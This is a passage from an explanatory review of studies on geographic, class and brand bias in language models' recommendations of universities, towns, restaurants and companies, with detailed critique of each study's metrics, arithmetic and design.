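A separate score, the Demographic Representation Score (DRS), is supposed to measure how well the universities suit the student. It averages reputation, the match between the student's interests and the recommended programme, and accessibility, which depends on distance:

*accessibility = e<sup>−λd</sup>*

Here *d* is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country, and λ (lambda) controls how fast accessibility falls with distance. The researchers set λ by hand to 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for moderate-class students and 0.001 for low-class students. New Delhi is about 6,700 km from London, so a British university's accessibility score is 0.51 for a high-class Indian student, 0.035 for a moderate-class one and 0.001 for a low-class one.

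With these λ values, a moderate-class student scores 0.02 to 0.05 at distances of 6,000 to 8,000 km, below the researchers' own target of 0.2 to 0.6. The published averages are also hard to reconcile with the formula. A high-class student should score at least about 0.135, even for a university on the opposite side of the Earth, yet Gemma's average for these students was 0.125. One possible explanation is that the researchers counted unmatched universities as zero.

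Distance between capitals is a poor proxy for cost. Every university in a student's own country scores 1 for access, so Stanford gets a perfect score for a low-income American student whatever it charges. The researchers acknowledge that their λ values may not reflect real financial or visa barriers.

They defend the use of distance with three references, at least one of which appears not to exist. They cite a paper by Garcia and Hunt in the proceedings of the 2020 Educational Data Mining conference, but it is missing from the conference's own list, *Full Proceedings*, and from dblp's independent index, *13th EDM 2020* (2020). Another reference gives its authors as Jane Doe and John Smith, the usual placeholder names.

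Better evidence partly supports the idea that distance matters more to poorer students. Pelegrini, Sá and França (2023), in *Factors associated with the mobility of college students in Brazil*, used a gravity model, which predicts movement between places from their distance and their attractions. They say quality and reputation attract students to distant institutions despite the cost of moving. *Talent is Everywhere, Mobility is Not* (2025) found that high-achieving students from poor families tended to stay at regional institutions, while equally able students from rich families moved more. Neither study justifies the particular values of λ.

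The DRS is also calculated inconsistently. Llama's average for the ordinary prompt is 0.3875 in one of the paper's tables and 0.5812 in another, although accessibility (0.3146) and reputation (0.8479) are the same in both. The higher figure is the sum of these two scores divided by two, and the lower one is the sum divided by three, as if the match with the student's interests were zero. The table with the lower figure divides by two for Mistral and Gemma, so it puts Mistral (0.4570) ahead of Llama. If all three averages are calculated the same way, Llama comes first.

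### Asking for universities nearer home

When the researchers added a request for "regionally accessible" universities, the number of countries represented in the recommendations rose from 22 to 37 for Gemma and from 27 to 43 for Mistral, but fell from 61 to 60 for Llama. The table gives the GRS of several countries before and after the change.

| Country | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
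| Ghana | 0 → 0.52 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Nigeria | 0 → 0.34 | 0.29 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.37 |
| Canada | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Italy | 0.90 → 0 | 0.81 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Japan | 0.97 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 | 0 → 0.29 |
| South Africa | 0.92 → 0 | 0.84 → 0 | 0.86 → 0 |
| India | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The gains for Ghana and Nigeria suggest that the models could name universities there but didn't usually recommend them. The collapses for Italy, Japan and South Africa are harder to believe, because the profiles included Italian, Japanese and South African students, and a model that followed the request should have recommended more universities in those countries. A score of zero could mean that a model named no universities in a country, or only ones with a reputation of zero. For this prompt, the paper doesn't publish the separate parts of the score, which would distinguish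 the two cases. The wording may also have affected the results, because the prompt asked for universities accessible "from my location" but gave only a nationality, which doesn't establish where a student lives.

When the simulated students asked for somewhere nearer, the average reputation of the recommended universities fell for every model. Converted back into QS ranks, with anything beyond 1,200 counted as 1,200, the averages went from about 183rd to 547th for Llama, from 318th to 605th for Mistral and from 490th to 839th for Gemma. Accessibility rose for Llama and Gemma but fell slightly for Mistral, so Mistral's new recommendations were less prestigious and, on this measure, no easier to reach.

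Recommendations with a lower average rank aren't necessarily worse, because the measure gives no credit for good local universities that QS leaves out.

### When a famous foreign university is good advice

The ordinary prompt was a request for universities likely to accept the student, and it contained no information about grades. Oxford rejects most of its applicants, so it is a weak answer for almost any student, though a better one for a student with an excellent record.

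Money matters at least as much, since a student with a full scholarship may pay less at a distant university than at one near home. A foreign degree makes particular sense if the subject is poorly taught at home or the student hopes to work abroad, but someone who wants to practise law in Nigeria has good reason to study there.

Immigration rules can also determine whether studying abroad is worth the cost, and chatbots may get them wrong. WES (2026), an organisation that assesses foreign qualifications, compared chatbots' answers about Canadian permanent residence. The free version of ChatGPT relied on outdated information, while the paid version of Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, answered correctly. A student who can't afford a subscription may therefore be more likely to get bad advice.

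The DRS can't account for any of this. For a poor student in Delhi, Harvard scores almost 1 for reputation and almost 0 for accessibility, while an unranked Indian university scores 0 and 1. If we ignore the match with the student's interests, both average 0.5, and IIT Bombay, 149th in the 2024 ranking, would average 0.94. IIT Bombay is also hard to get into, but lists for Indian students that never include such a university are difficult to defend on either prestige or cost.

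Matching actual enrolment patterns would not be a good standard either. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding by Gupta and Ranjan that top-ranked institutions received 72.45% of models' suggestions but had only 8.56% of real enrolment. Some of that gap is probably due to bad advice. But if able students from poor families stay close to home because they lack money or information, a chatbot that copied enrolment patterns would recommend the same limited choices to later applicants. A more useful answer would pair an ambitious choice with a strong university nearby, and give the costs and scholarships for both.

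### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have repeated the 360-profile test on larger or newer models, though other studies address parts of it. Meltwater, which sells a service that tracks how often chatbots mention an organisation, reports that Stanford and Harvard dominated answers in both the US and UK markets in April and May 2026. Its questions were about alumni networks and future earnings, topics that favour famous universities, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

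Small models may exaggerate the geographic bias. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models which of two academics should get access to a paywalled article. When the academic from the richer country was listed first, Gemma and Llama chose the academic from the poorer country less than 6% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Gemini did so more often. The order of the names also had a large effect, so these results are only a rough guide to how the models would recommend universities.

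The effect of economic class has better support. In *Where Should I Study?*, the universities Mistral recommended had an average rank of about 44 for high-class students and 513 for low-class ones. For Llama, the averages were about 116 and 249. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models, including GPT-5.2. They had the models act as school counsellors and collected 243,000 multiple-choice answers about invented pupils. When the description gave only a label such as "low-income", the models rated low-income pupils' college prospects 0.42 points lower than an unlabelled pupil's on a four-point scale, and affluent pupils' prospects 0.47 points higher.

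The average effect of the economic labels fell from 0.31 points to 0.08 when the description included average grades and attendance. The ordinary prompt for the 360 students had no such details, so part of its class gap might disappear for a real student who mentions their grades. Adamczyk and colleagues didn't ask for university names, so it is unknown whether grades would also change which countries a model recommends.

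## Recommendations of cities, neighbourhoods and local businesses

Geographic bias can also occur within a country, when a model keeps naming the same few cities, or the same few restaurants in each city. In *Unequal Opportunities*, Dudy and colleagues (2025) asked six models which American cities and towns to move to, visit or start a business in. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier.

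### Where to move, travel or open a shop

The *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* (2025) lists twelve questions posted on Reddit, four for each purpose. One family wanted a cheap town in Michigan within walking distance of a lake or river, ideally with fewer than 30,000 people. Another person wanted to open a coffee bookstore in Oregon for young customers. The researchers also wrote twelve short questions without such details, for example a request for towns to move to in Michigan. All 24 questions named a state or a small region, so the answers show which towns a model tends to recommend within Michigan, but not whether it tends to recommend Michigan over Alabama.

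The researchers compared the recommended places on characteristics such as race, income, rent, poverty and unemployment, and found consistent demographic biases. They warn that the recommendations could have a "rich-get-richer" effect and widen economic gaps.

For that to happen, models have to favour places that are already well off, people have to move to recommended places they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and the newcomers have to make those places richer relative to other places. The study tested only the first condition. Recommending Grand Rapids has no effect on a family that would have moved there anyway, and newcomers can raise rents as well as incomes.

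Whether a model recommends prominent places too often also depends on the baseline. Suppose it names a city of 200,000 people 20 times and a town of 2,000 people once. Counting recommendations per place would show a bias towards the city, but counting them per resident would show a bias towards the town, which gets five times as many for its population. Neither count matters much to the family in Michigan, because any city of 200,000 is a poor answer to their question.

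Models may also name large cities because they know more about them. Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, found early evidence of this in five models that are now long out of date. They asked the models for salaries, employers' local headcounts and driving times in 384 American metropolitan areas. GPT-4's salary estimates were off by an average of 13.2% in the ten largest areas and 23.4% in the ten smallest. For headcounts, the errors were 68.6% and 244.2%. However, an area's size accounted for at most 17% of the variation in any model's errors.

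Percentage errors probably exaggerate the gap for employers. A model that guesses 1,000 workers at a plant with 250 is off by 300%, while one that guesses 250 at a plant with 1,000 is off by only 75%, and small cities tend to have smaller employers. Some errors may also come from models' difficulty with numbers. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested local knowledge with more than 12,000 questions and answers and found serious weaknesses in numerical reasoning on census data.

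### What a full list adds

Dudy and colleagues used three measures of how concentrated a model's recommendations were:

- The *concentration index* is the share of all recommendations that go to the five most frequent towns.
- *Entropy* is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each town's share of the recommendations. It rises as a model spreads its recommendations more evenly over more towns.
- The *Theil index* is (1/*M*) Σ (*f*/μ) ln(*f*/μ), where *M* is the number of different towns named, *f* is how often the model named each one and μ is the average of those counts. It is zero if every named town has the same count.

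All three use only the towns the model named. Suppose a state has 100 towns and a researcher asks each of two models ten times for five towns. The first model gives the same five every time, and the second never repeats a town.

| Measure | Same five towns every time | Fifty different towns |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | 1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 1.61 | 3.91 |
| Theil index, named towns only | 0 | 0 |
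| Theil index, all 100 towns | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Share of towns never named | 95% | 50% |

The Theil index for named towns is zero for both models, although one of them never names 95 towns. Dudy and colleagues propose this index because, they say, entropy could make a model that repeats five places look more diverse than one that varies them. In this example, however, only entropy ranks the models correctly.

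Adding the towns with no recommendations fixes the problem, but it requires a full list of towns. With that list, the researcher can also report an *omission rate*, the share of existing entities that a model never names. Such lists are easy to get for towns but take much more work for restaurants, which open and close all the time.

### Restaurants in five American cities

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, by Lin Chen, Guangyuan Weng and Esteban Moro, compares models' answers with business listings. The study covers 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco, and 320 invented users, one for each combination of five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four types of visitor, from local resident to tourist. Five models answered for every user in every neighbourhood, once from memory and once with a list of real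 venues, for a total of 972,800 queries.

The researchers looked for each name that a model gave from memory in a database of food businesses compiled in 2024.

| Model | Names that matched no listed venue | Listed venues never named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 90.4% |
| Average, including Llama 3.3 70B | 31.1% | 94.2% |

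The newer OpenAI and Google models did better on both measures than the older ones, but each still left out more than 90% of venues. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search significantly reduced its share of unmatched names in only two of the five cities, and it left out significantly more venues in three.

Both averages may make the recommendations look worse than they were. The researchers asked for "restaurants", but their database includes coffee and tea shops, so some of the omitted venues were not what the user wanted. The rate of unmatched names counts each different name once per neighbourhood, so an invented name that one user received counts as much as a real one that all 320 received. The typical user may therefore have seen fewer invented names than 31.1% suggests.

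Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visits to food businesses, fewer Yelp reviews, fewer graduates and lower population density. In New York, the rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several outer neighbourhoods. When the researchers held the other factors fixed, the rate was also higher in richer neighbourhoods, which they suggest may have more small restaurants that residents know well but few people write about.

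Models left out more venues in areas with fewer visits and reviews, but a neighbourhood's income and education levels made no significant difference.

### Choosing from a list of real venues

In the experiment with a list, Chen, Weng and Moro drew 100 real venues at random for each neighbourhood and told the models to choose ten of them for each user. Invented names almost disappeared, but on average a model still did not choose 41.5% of the venues for any of the 320 users.

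Each user could receive only ten venues, so 90 were left out every time. But if a model chose at random, the chance of it leaving out the same venue all 320 times would be about two in a quadrillion (0.9<sup>320</sup>). The models were clearly selecting the same kinds of venue repeatedly.

The number of Yelp reviews was by far the strongest predictor of whether a venue was ever chosen, with a coefficient about 14 times that of its Yelp rating. Venues with higher prices and more visitors were also more likely to be chosen. There is therefore only weak evidence that venues were left out because they were bad, which would be a sensible reason to omit them.

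The models also tended to omit the same venues. The share that all five omitted was 18.8%, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions had been independent.

Some of this agreement may come from the order of the list. *Invisible to the Machine* cites earlier research in which the order of the candidates affected models' recommendations. Chen, Weng and Moro describe drawing one sample per neighbourhood but don't mention reshuffling it. If the same venue was 87th on the list for every model and every user, the models could agree about it only because they all favour the top of the list. Order can't explain why reviews mattered so much, because the sample was random. Shuffling the list for each query would show how much of the 41.5% is due to order.

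The newest models may be less selective. The July 2026 version of the study tested three models and found an omission rate of 47.5%. If the two models added since then explain the whole change in that rate, their average omission rate is about 33%.

The recommendations also depended on the user. Venues recommended to users with household incomes above $200,000 cost more than twice as much per transaction as those recommended to the poorest users, and tourists got more expensive recommendations than residents did. Part of this is sensible, since richer people can afford more. But even when every user in a city had the same generous budget, venues recommended to the richest users cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest.

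### A census of cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali

Vladimir Pitenin's *Invisible to the Machine* covers a smaller market in more detail, listing 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali, Indonesia, that are popular with tourists and remote workers. Google's mapping service returns at most 20 places per search, so Pitenin kept dividing crowded areas into smaller cells until each search returned fewer than 20 places or the cells reached a minimum size.

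Four systems with web search (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar) then answered 96 questions several times each over seven days. The questions covered eight kinds of customer, including a couple planning a date, a vegan and a backpacker on a budget, with six wordings for each customer in each area.

The 2,208 answers contained 9,791 recommendations but covered only 689 venues. No system recommended the other 85.6% of venues in the market. If the recommendations had been spread randomly, at an average of about two per venue, only about 13% would have been left out. Obscurity doesn't fully explain the omissions, because 72.6% of venues with at least 50 Google ratings were also never recommended.

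Among the venues that did appear, the most frequent, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, had 1.9% of the recommendations, and the top 25 together had 28.5%. A study that counted only the named venues would therefore have concluded that recommendations were spread fairly widely.

Pitenin then compared venues to see which characteristics were associated with being recommended. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no association. For reviews, web mentions and ratings, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between venues.

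| Characteristic | Odds of being recommended | Odds of being named first, among recommended venues |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More Google reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

Highly rated venues tended to rank higher in the answer, but they weren't more likely to appear in it. This fits how a chatbot with web search works, since it has to find pages about a venue before it can compare that venue with others. However, the associations don't prove that a new website would help, because well-run businesses are more likely to have websites and may attract attention for other reasons.

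Pitenin's employer, Norly, funded the study and sells tools for managing reviews and visibility in AI answers, so it has an interest in the finding that online documentation matters. Pitenin published the analysis plan before the main data collection and reports results that don't help the company, including the lack of benefit from a listing on Foursquare, a public directory of places. An early analysis had shown a benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.70, but the ratio fell to 0.84 and was no longer significant after Pitenin corrected errors in matching names.

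The census is complete only for places that Google lists under food and drink. A comparison with Foursquare suggests that a very broad definition, including small street stalls, could give about 9,400 places, which would put the omission rate above 92%. But the rate could fall if researchers asked more questions, or asked in Indonesian about cheap places where local people eat.

### Invented, misspelled and closed venues

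Only one name in the Bali answers looked invented, and it accounted for 0.08% of mentions. This figure isn't comparable with the 31.1% in the American study, because Chen, Weng and Moro count every unmatched name as an invention. In Bali, 19.7% of mentions had no match at first, but when Pitenin checked them, almost two-fifths turned out to be nicknames, old names or other spellings of listed venues. After these corrections, 12.1% of all mentions were still unresolved and could include more invented names, so 0.08% is a minimum.

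Some of the restaurants counted as invented in the American study are therefore probably real ones under other names, or ones that opened after 2024. Chen, Weng and Moro checked their results against listings from 2026 and found a correlation of 0.986 between neighbourhoods' old and new rates. The same neighbourhoods therefore had the highest rates, but the overall level could still have dropped. The Bali systems also had web search, although it made little difference to GPT-6 Luna in the American study.

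Closed venues were a bigger practical problem in Bali, where the systems recommended 14 permanently closed businesses a total of 93 times. Old reviews and articles stay online after a café shuts, so a chatbot that relies on them may keep recommending it.

### Why these studies can't show favouritism between countries

The American study compared venues only within the United States, and the Bali study only within Bali, so neither could show whether a model favours one country over another. In ChoiceEval, the ten weekend cities Gemini recommended most often were all American. A restaurant audit that named the city in each question could not have detected that preference, however many restaurants it covered.

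The omission rates of 94.2% and 85.6% also can't be compared as measures of how well chatbots treat the United States and Indonesia. The American figure is an average over single models, while the Bali figure combines four systems with web search, and most of the Bali customers asked for something specific. A fair comparison would ask the same models the same questions about neighbourhoods in each country with similar numbers of restaurants, reviews and visitors.

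*Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2025) compared countries using about 100,000 travel requests to five models. Recommendations for poorer countries were less distinctive and named fewer places. This is evidence that the models give worse answers about those countries, but it doesn't show whether they favour richer countries as destinations, because the travellers in the requests had already chosen a country.

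### The simulated effect on visits and revenue

Chen, Weng and Moro also estimated what would happen if 10% of decisions about where to eat followed the models' recommendations. For each venue they calculated

*change in visits = 0.10 × (share of recommendations − share of visits) × total visits in the neighbourhood*

and multiplied the result by the venue's median spend per transaction. Suppose a neighbourhood has a million visits a year. A burger restaurant with 2% of the visits and no recommendations loses 2,000 visits, or $24,000 at $12 each. A seafood restaurant with 0.1% of the visits and 1% of the recommendations gains 900, or $45,000 at $50 each.

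The table shows some of the average results per location.

| Type of business | Simulated change in revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$23,840 |
| Bars | +$20,576 |
| Independent restaurants | +$14,326 |
| Cafés | −$3,913 |
| Fast food | −$13,525 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$35,767 |
| McDonald's | −$42,354 |

These results suggest that models don't always favour the best-known names. McDonald's, for example, lost more visits than any other brand. The kind of text in which a name appears may matter more than its fame, since people rarely include McDonald's in guides to the best restaurants in Chicago.

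The simulation is consistent with the finding that models favour well-known venues. A popular venue is more likely than an obscure one to be recommended at least once, but it loses visits in the simulation if its share of recommendations is smaller than its share of visits. The average gain for independents could come from a few well-reviewed ones that gain a great deal while many others lose, since any restaurant with no recommendations loses 10% of its visits.

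The dollar figures depend on several assumptions. The 10% is assumed rather than forecast, and the effects shrink in proportion if fewer people follow the advice. At 1%, the loss for each McDonald's would be about $4,200. The simulation holds prices and the total number of visits fixed, and assumes that popular restaurants always have room for more customers. People who switch from fast food to seafood pay seafood prices, so total spending can rise even though people have no more money to spend.

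The mix of simulated users probably affects the results too. The researchers weighted all 320 profiles equally, so a quarter of the simulated customers are tourists and a fifth have household incomes above $200,000. The models recommended the most expensive venues to these users. Weighting the profiles to match each city's actual diners would probably reduce the shift away from fast food.

The most doubtful assumption is that people who ask a chatbot would otherwise eat where the average person in the neighbourhood eats. Someone who wants a quick burger or a coffee on the way to work rarely needs advice, while someone planning a birthday dinner might. If most questions come from people who were already going to a sit-down restaurant, the chatbot's recommendations mainly move customers between independent restaurants and take few from McDonald's.

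## Tests that change only the name or force a choice

The restaurants a chatbot recommends may differ from those it leaves out in price, food and reviews, so an audit of real recommendations can't easily show why it chose them. Controlled tests are somewhat less realistic, but they remove these differences by changing only the name in a text or by making the model choose between two options.

### Swapping company names

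Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, ran a very large name-swap test using sentences with a blank for the company's name. In one, customers keep finding defects in several of the company's main products, and the model has to rate the implied product quality from "excellent" to "poor". The sentence is meant to determine the rating, so Toyota should get the same rating as a little-known manufacturer in Kenya. Because only the name changes, the researchers count any consistent difference as bias.

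Four tasks of this kind tested companies, covering product quality, financial risk, regulatory violations and the sentiment of the text. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task and listed 1,200 companies, 200 each from Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania and South America. Every region has 20 companies in each of ten industries, so differences in industry mix, such as more banks or arms makers in one region, can't explain a gap between regions. The researchers put every company into every sentence and tested 16 open-weight models in three languages and with four prompt formats. The models, which anyone can download, came out between December 2023 and April 2025. The company tests alone produced about 945 million predictions.

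Each label has a weight, such as 5 for "excellent" and 1 for "poor". The raw score is the average weight, based on the probability that the model gives each label:

*raw score = Σ (label weight × label probability)*

The researchers then compare the company with all the others in the same sentence:

*normalised score = (raw score − μ) / σ*

Here μ is the average raw score for that sentence across all 1,200 companies, and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. The table shows the calculation for two invented companies, using the sentence about defects.

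| Step | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "poor" (weight 1) | 80% | 90% |
| Probability of "below average" (weight 2) | 20% | 10% |
| Raw score | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Normalised score, if μ = 1.15 and σ = 0.05 | +1 | −1 |

The model would call both companies' products "poor", but their normalised scores are two standard deviations apart. Because the scores are divided by σ, a model with tiny differences between companies can produce the same normalised scores as a model with huge ones. A company's final score is its average over all the sentences. It mainly shows how consistently the models rate that company above or below the others, and is a poor measure of how often a new name would change the label.

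### The gap between Western and other companies

Western companies scored 0.045 on average, and companies from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) scored −0.023. The gap of 0.068 is statistically significant and equals about 0.6 standard deviations of the companies' scores (Cohen's *d* = 0.596). If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen Western company would outscore a randomly chosen one from the Global South about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

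Llama-3-8B and several Qwen3 models departed from this pattern, giving African companies neutral or slightly positive scores. The gap was nearly five times as wide when the blank held a country's name instead of a company's, with Western industrialised countries averaging 0.277 and the Global South −0.053, although most of the tasks for countries were different.

Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones. Across companies, countries and politicians, the average distance of the scores from zero was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones (*d* = 0.293, a small effect).

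The result for instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model to follow requests, is less certain. Elbouanani and colleagues report that it reduced the average distance from 0.432 to 0.346, with an effect size of 0.086, which is negligible on their scale. But 0.086 is exactly the difference between the two averages, and they report the same two averages for the variation between languages, with an effect size of 0.434. At least one of these figures is probably a copying error. Comparisons of individual models do support a reduction, since the untuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3-70B all had stronger biases than the tuned ones.

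The design also assumes that each sentence has one clearly correct label, which is doubtful for the finer scales. Violations have six grades, from "no violation" to "fraud", and the models' average F1 score on them was only 0.375 (F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1). Weak models explain some of that, but a sentence may also be ambiguous between a "moderate" and a "major" violation. Using background knowledge about the company to decide isn't then obviously a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world.

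The effect on accuracy was small for most companies. The largest reported drop in F1 for a company was 0.06, for an Ethiopian state arms maker on the sentiment task. Replacing every name with "X" didn't significantly change accuracy.

All of these tasks ask the model to classify a sentence about a company, not to recommend a company to buy from. The results therefore apply most directly to software that screens suppliers or scores credit risk. How a model rates a company in such a test may not match how often it recommends that company. For example, it could rate a Brazilian shoe company fairly and never mention it to customers in São Paulo.

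### Fame or place

The companies with the highest scores were Google (0.82), Microsoft (0.69), Coca-Cola (0.64), LVMH (0.64) and Toyota (0.57). Google's score is twelve times the gap between Western companies and those of the Global South. The five come from three continents, but all are very famous, so the regional gap could exist because the list has more famous companies from the West than from the Global South.

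The results for Oceania suggest the same thing. In a supplementary set of models, companies from Oceania did worse than North American and European ones, although Australia and New Zealand are rich and Western. The region has only about 45 million people, so a list of 200 of its companies includes many that few people elsewhere have heard of. This is only a hint, because the list may also include companies from poorer Pacific islands.

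Being well known doesn't always raise a company's score. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company (−0.59), and TEPCO, the Japanese operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant (−0.28), had some of the lowest scores, and both are well known for bad news.

An earlier study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), tested GPT-4o and three small open models on global and local brands of shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. The models chose a positive, neutral or negative word to fill a blank in a sentence about a brand, such as Nike or the Nigerian shoe brand Jmofs. In a reversed version, the sentence contained the word and the model chose the brand. In both versions, all four models tended to match global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones, with rank correlations from 0.037 to 0.490.

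Nike is both more famous than Jmofs and from a richer country, so the researchers repeated the test with only the phrases "global brand" and "local brand". GPT-4o's correlations were higher without names (0.394 and 0.570) than with them (0.143 and 0.058), so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. But the phrase "global brand" itself suggests success, so the test removes the effect of particular companies' fame but not the reputation of famous companies in general.

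The country-of-origin test gave nearly the opposite result. In each prompt, the researchers named the user's country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. They did this for all 193 members of the United Nations. The table shows how often each model recommended the local brand.

| Model | Shoes | Clothing | Drinks | Electronics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 75% |
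| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 83% | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-7B | 0% | 21% | 72% | 0% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 76% |

GPT-4o associated global brands with more positive words but usually recommended local ones, so the words a model associates with a type of company don't reliably predict whether it will recommend that type. The high figures for local brands have a weakness, though, because GPT-4o didn't have to name a brand, as it would for a real customer. It recommended a local shoe brand for 191 of the 193 countries, which must include several tiny ones that probably have no shoe industry.

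In another test, Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked models to suggest gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor one. GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand for 98.9% of the friends in rich countries and 2.0% of those in poor ones. The friends' budgets shouldn't matter, because the giver pays for the gifts. However, putting both friends in one prompt may have encouraged the models to treat them differently.

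### A famous brand against unknown ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested the effect of brand fame but did not compare countries. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. Picking at random would select the real brand 10% of the time, but the models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

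This preference was total but easy to overcome. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 stars in the customer rating, or a price 7.3% lower, was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. The rating estimate combines three models that responded very differently. With the smallest rating advantage tested, about 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. With Claude, its win rate levelled off at 42.5%, however large the rating advantage.

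The researchers repeated part of the test with batteries and USB cables, where the famous brands were Duracell, which is American, and Anker, which is Chinese. Both won every time when the specifications were equal. When a rival had a slightly higher rating, Anker lost 43% of the time and Duracell lost 67%. Fame can therefore help a brand that isn't American.

Fame had its greatest effect when the model had no prices or ratings to compare, as with open questions such as those in ChoiceEval. But an invented brand is an extreme case of obscurity, and it may be reasonable for a model not to recommend a company that is absent from its training data. The experiment doesn't show how a model would choose between a very famous brand and a moderately famous one.

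Investment advice shows a similar concentration on famous names. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including the Chinese models Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, to recommend investments for people with different budgets, time horizons and attitudes to risk. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount recommended for every model, and Apple was among the top two for six of them. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of the stock money into Apple. The researchers estimate that Microsoft appeared in about 83% of GPT-4o's stock recommendations.

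Zhi and colleagues suggest that the models favour companies with heavy media coverage, but didn't test this or compare companies by country. Apple and Microsoft are also among the world's most valuable companies, so a neutral adviser who followed the market would recommend both, but wouldn't put nearly a third of the money into Apple, which makes up less than a tenth of the main index of large American companies. Many of the prompts also gave the budget in US dollars, which may have suggested an American investor.

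### Comparing equally famous companies

Separating the effect of a company's country from that of its fame requires a measure of fame, such as how often the company's name appears in a large collection of web text. The simplest method is *matching*, which compares companies from different regions only if they are about equally famous. In the invented example below, each region has 100 companies.

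| Fame | Western companies | Their average score | Global South companies | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known | 60 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Little known | 40 | −0.05 | 90 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 0.10 | 100 | −0.025 |

Companies of equal fame have equal scores, so the Western average is higher by 0.125 only because more of the Western companies are famous. If the widely known companies from the Global South had averaged 0.15 instead of 0.20, fame could not have explained the 0.05 difference between them and the widely known Western companies, and the company's country would have been a more likely cause.

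A *regression* does the same job without dividing companies into groups:

*score = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(mentions) + c × Western + error*

"Western" is 1 for a Western company and 0 for one from the Global South. *b* is the change in score when a company has ten times as many mentions, and *c* is the gap that remains between Western and Global South companies that are equally famous. If Western companies typically have ten times as many mentions and *b* is 0.05, fame would explain 0.05 of the 0.068 gap that Elbouanani and colleagues found, and *c* would be 0.018.

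Both methods need companies from different countries that are similarly famous. No company in Zimbabwe is as famous as Google, so a regression that includes Google and Zimbabwean companies has to extrapolate to estimate how a model would treat a Zimbabwean company that famous. A simple count of mentions also weights praise and scandal equally, which would give the wrong prediction for TEPCO. The researcher could add a measure of how positive the coverage is, or leave out companies best known for a disaster.

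It's also debatable whether to control for fame. If American companies are famous partly because English-language media write about them more, fame is one way a company's country affects its treatment. A Nigerian company still loses customers if models leave it out because its name is rare in their training data. The unadjusted gap shows how companies are actually treated, though adjusting for fame can help developers decide what to fix. Training on more text about Nigerian companies might help if the cause is fame, but would help less if the model rates companies lower for being Nigerian.

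The four company studies each handle part of the problem.

| Study | Compares companies by country or region | Separates out fame |
|---|---|---|
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Yes, across six regions | No, although it balances industries |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Partly, through global and local brands | Partly, through the versions without names |
| Chu and Hou | No | Yes, with real and invented brands |
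| Zhi and colleagues | No | No |

None of the four compares equally famous companies from different countries. The studies of restaurants in American cities and in Bali included the number of reviews in their regressions, but each covered a single country. Elbouanani and colleagues already have the scores, regions and industries of 1,200 companies, so adding a count of mentions for each company would be a fairly easy way to estimate *c*.

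A cleaner experiment would use invented companies. A researcher could describe two identical products, one from a new company in Germany and the other from a new company in Kenya, using made-up names that suggest neither country. Since neither company would be known, a consistent preference would have to come from the country. The result might not apply to famous companies, which models associate with much more than their location.

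### Forced choices between places

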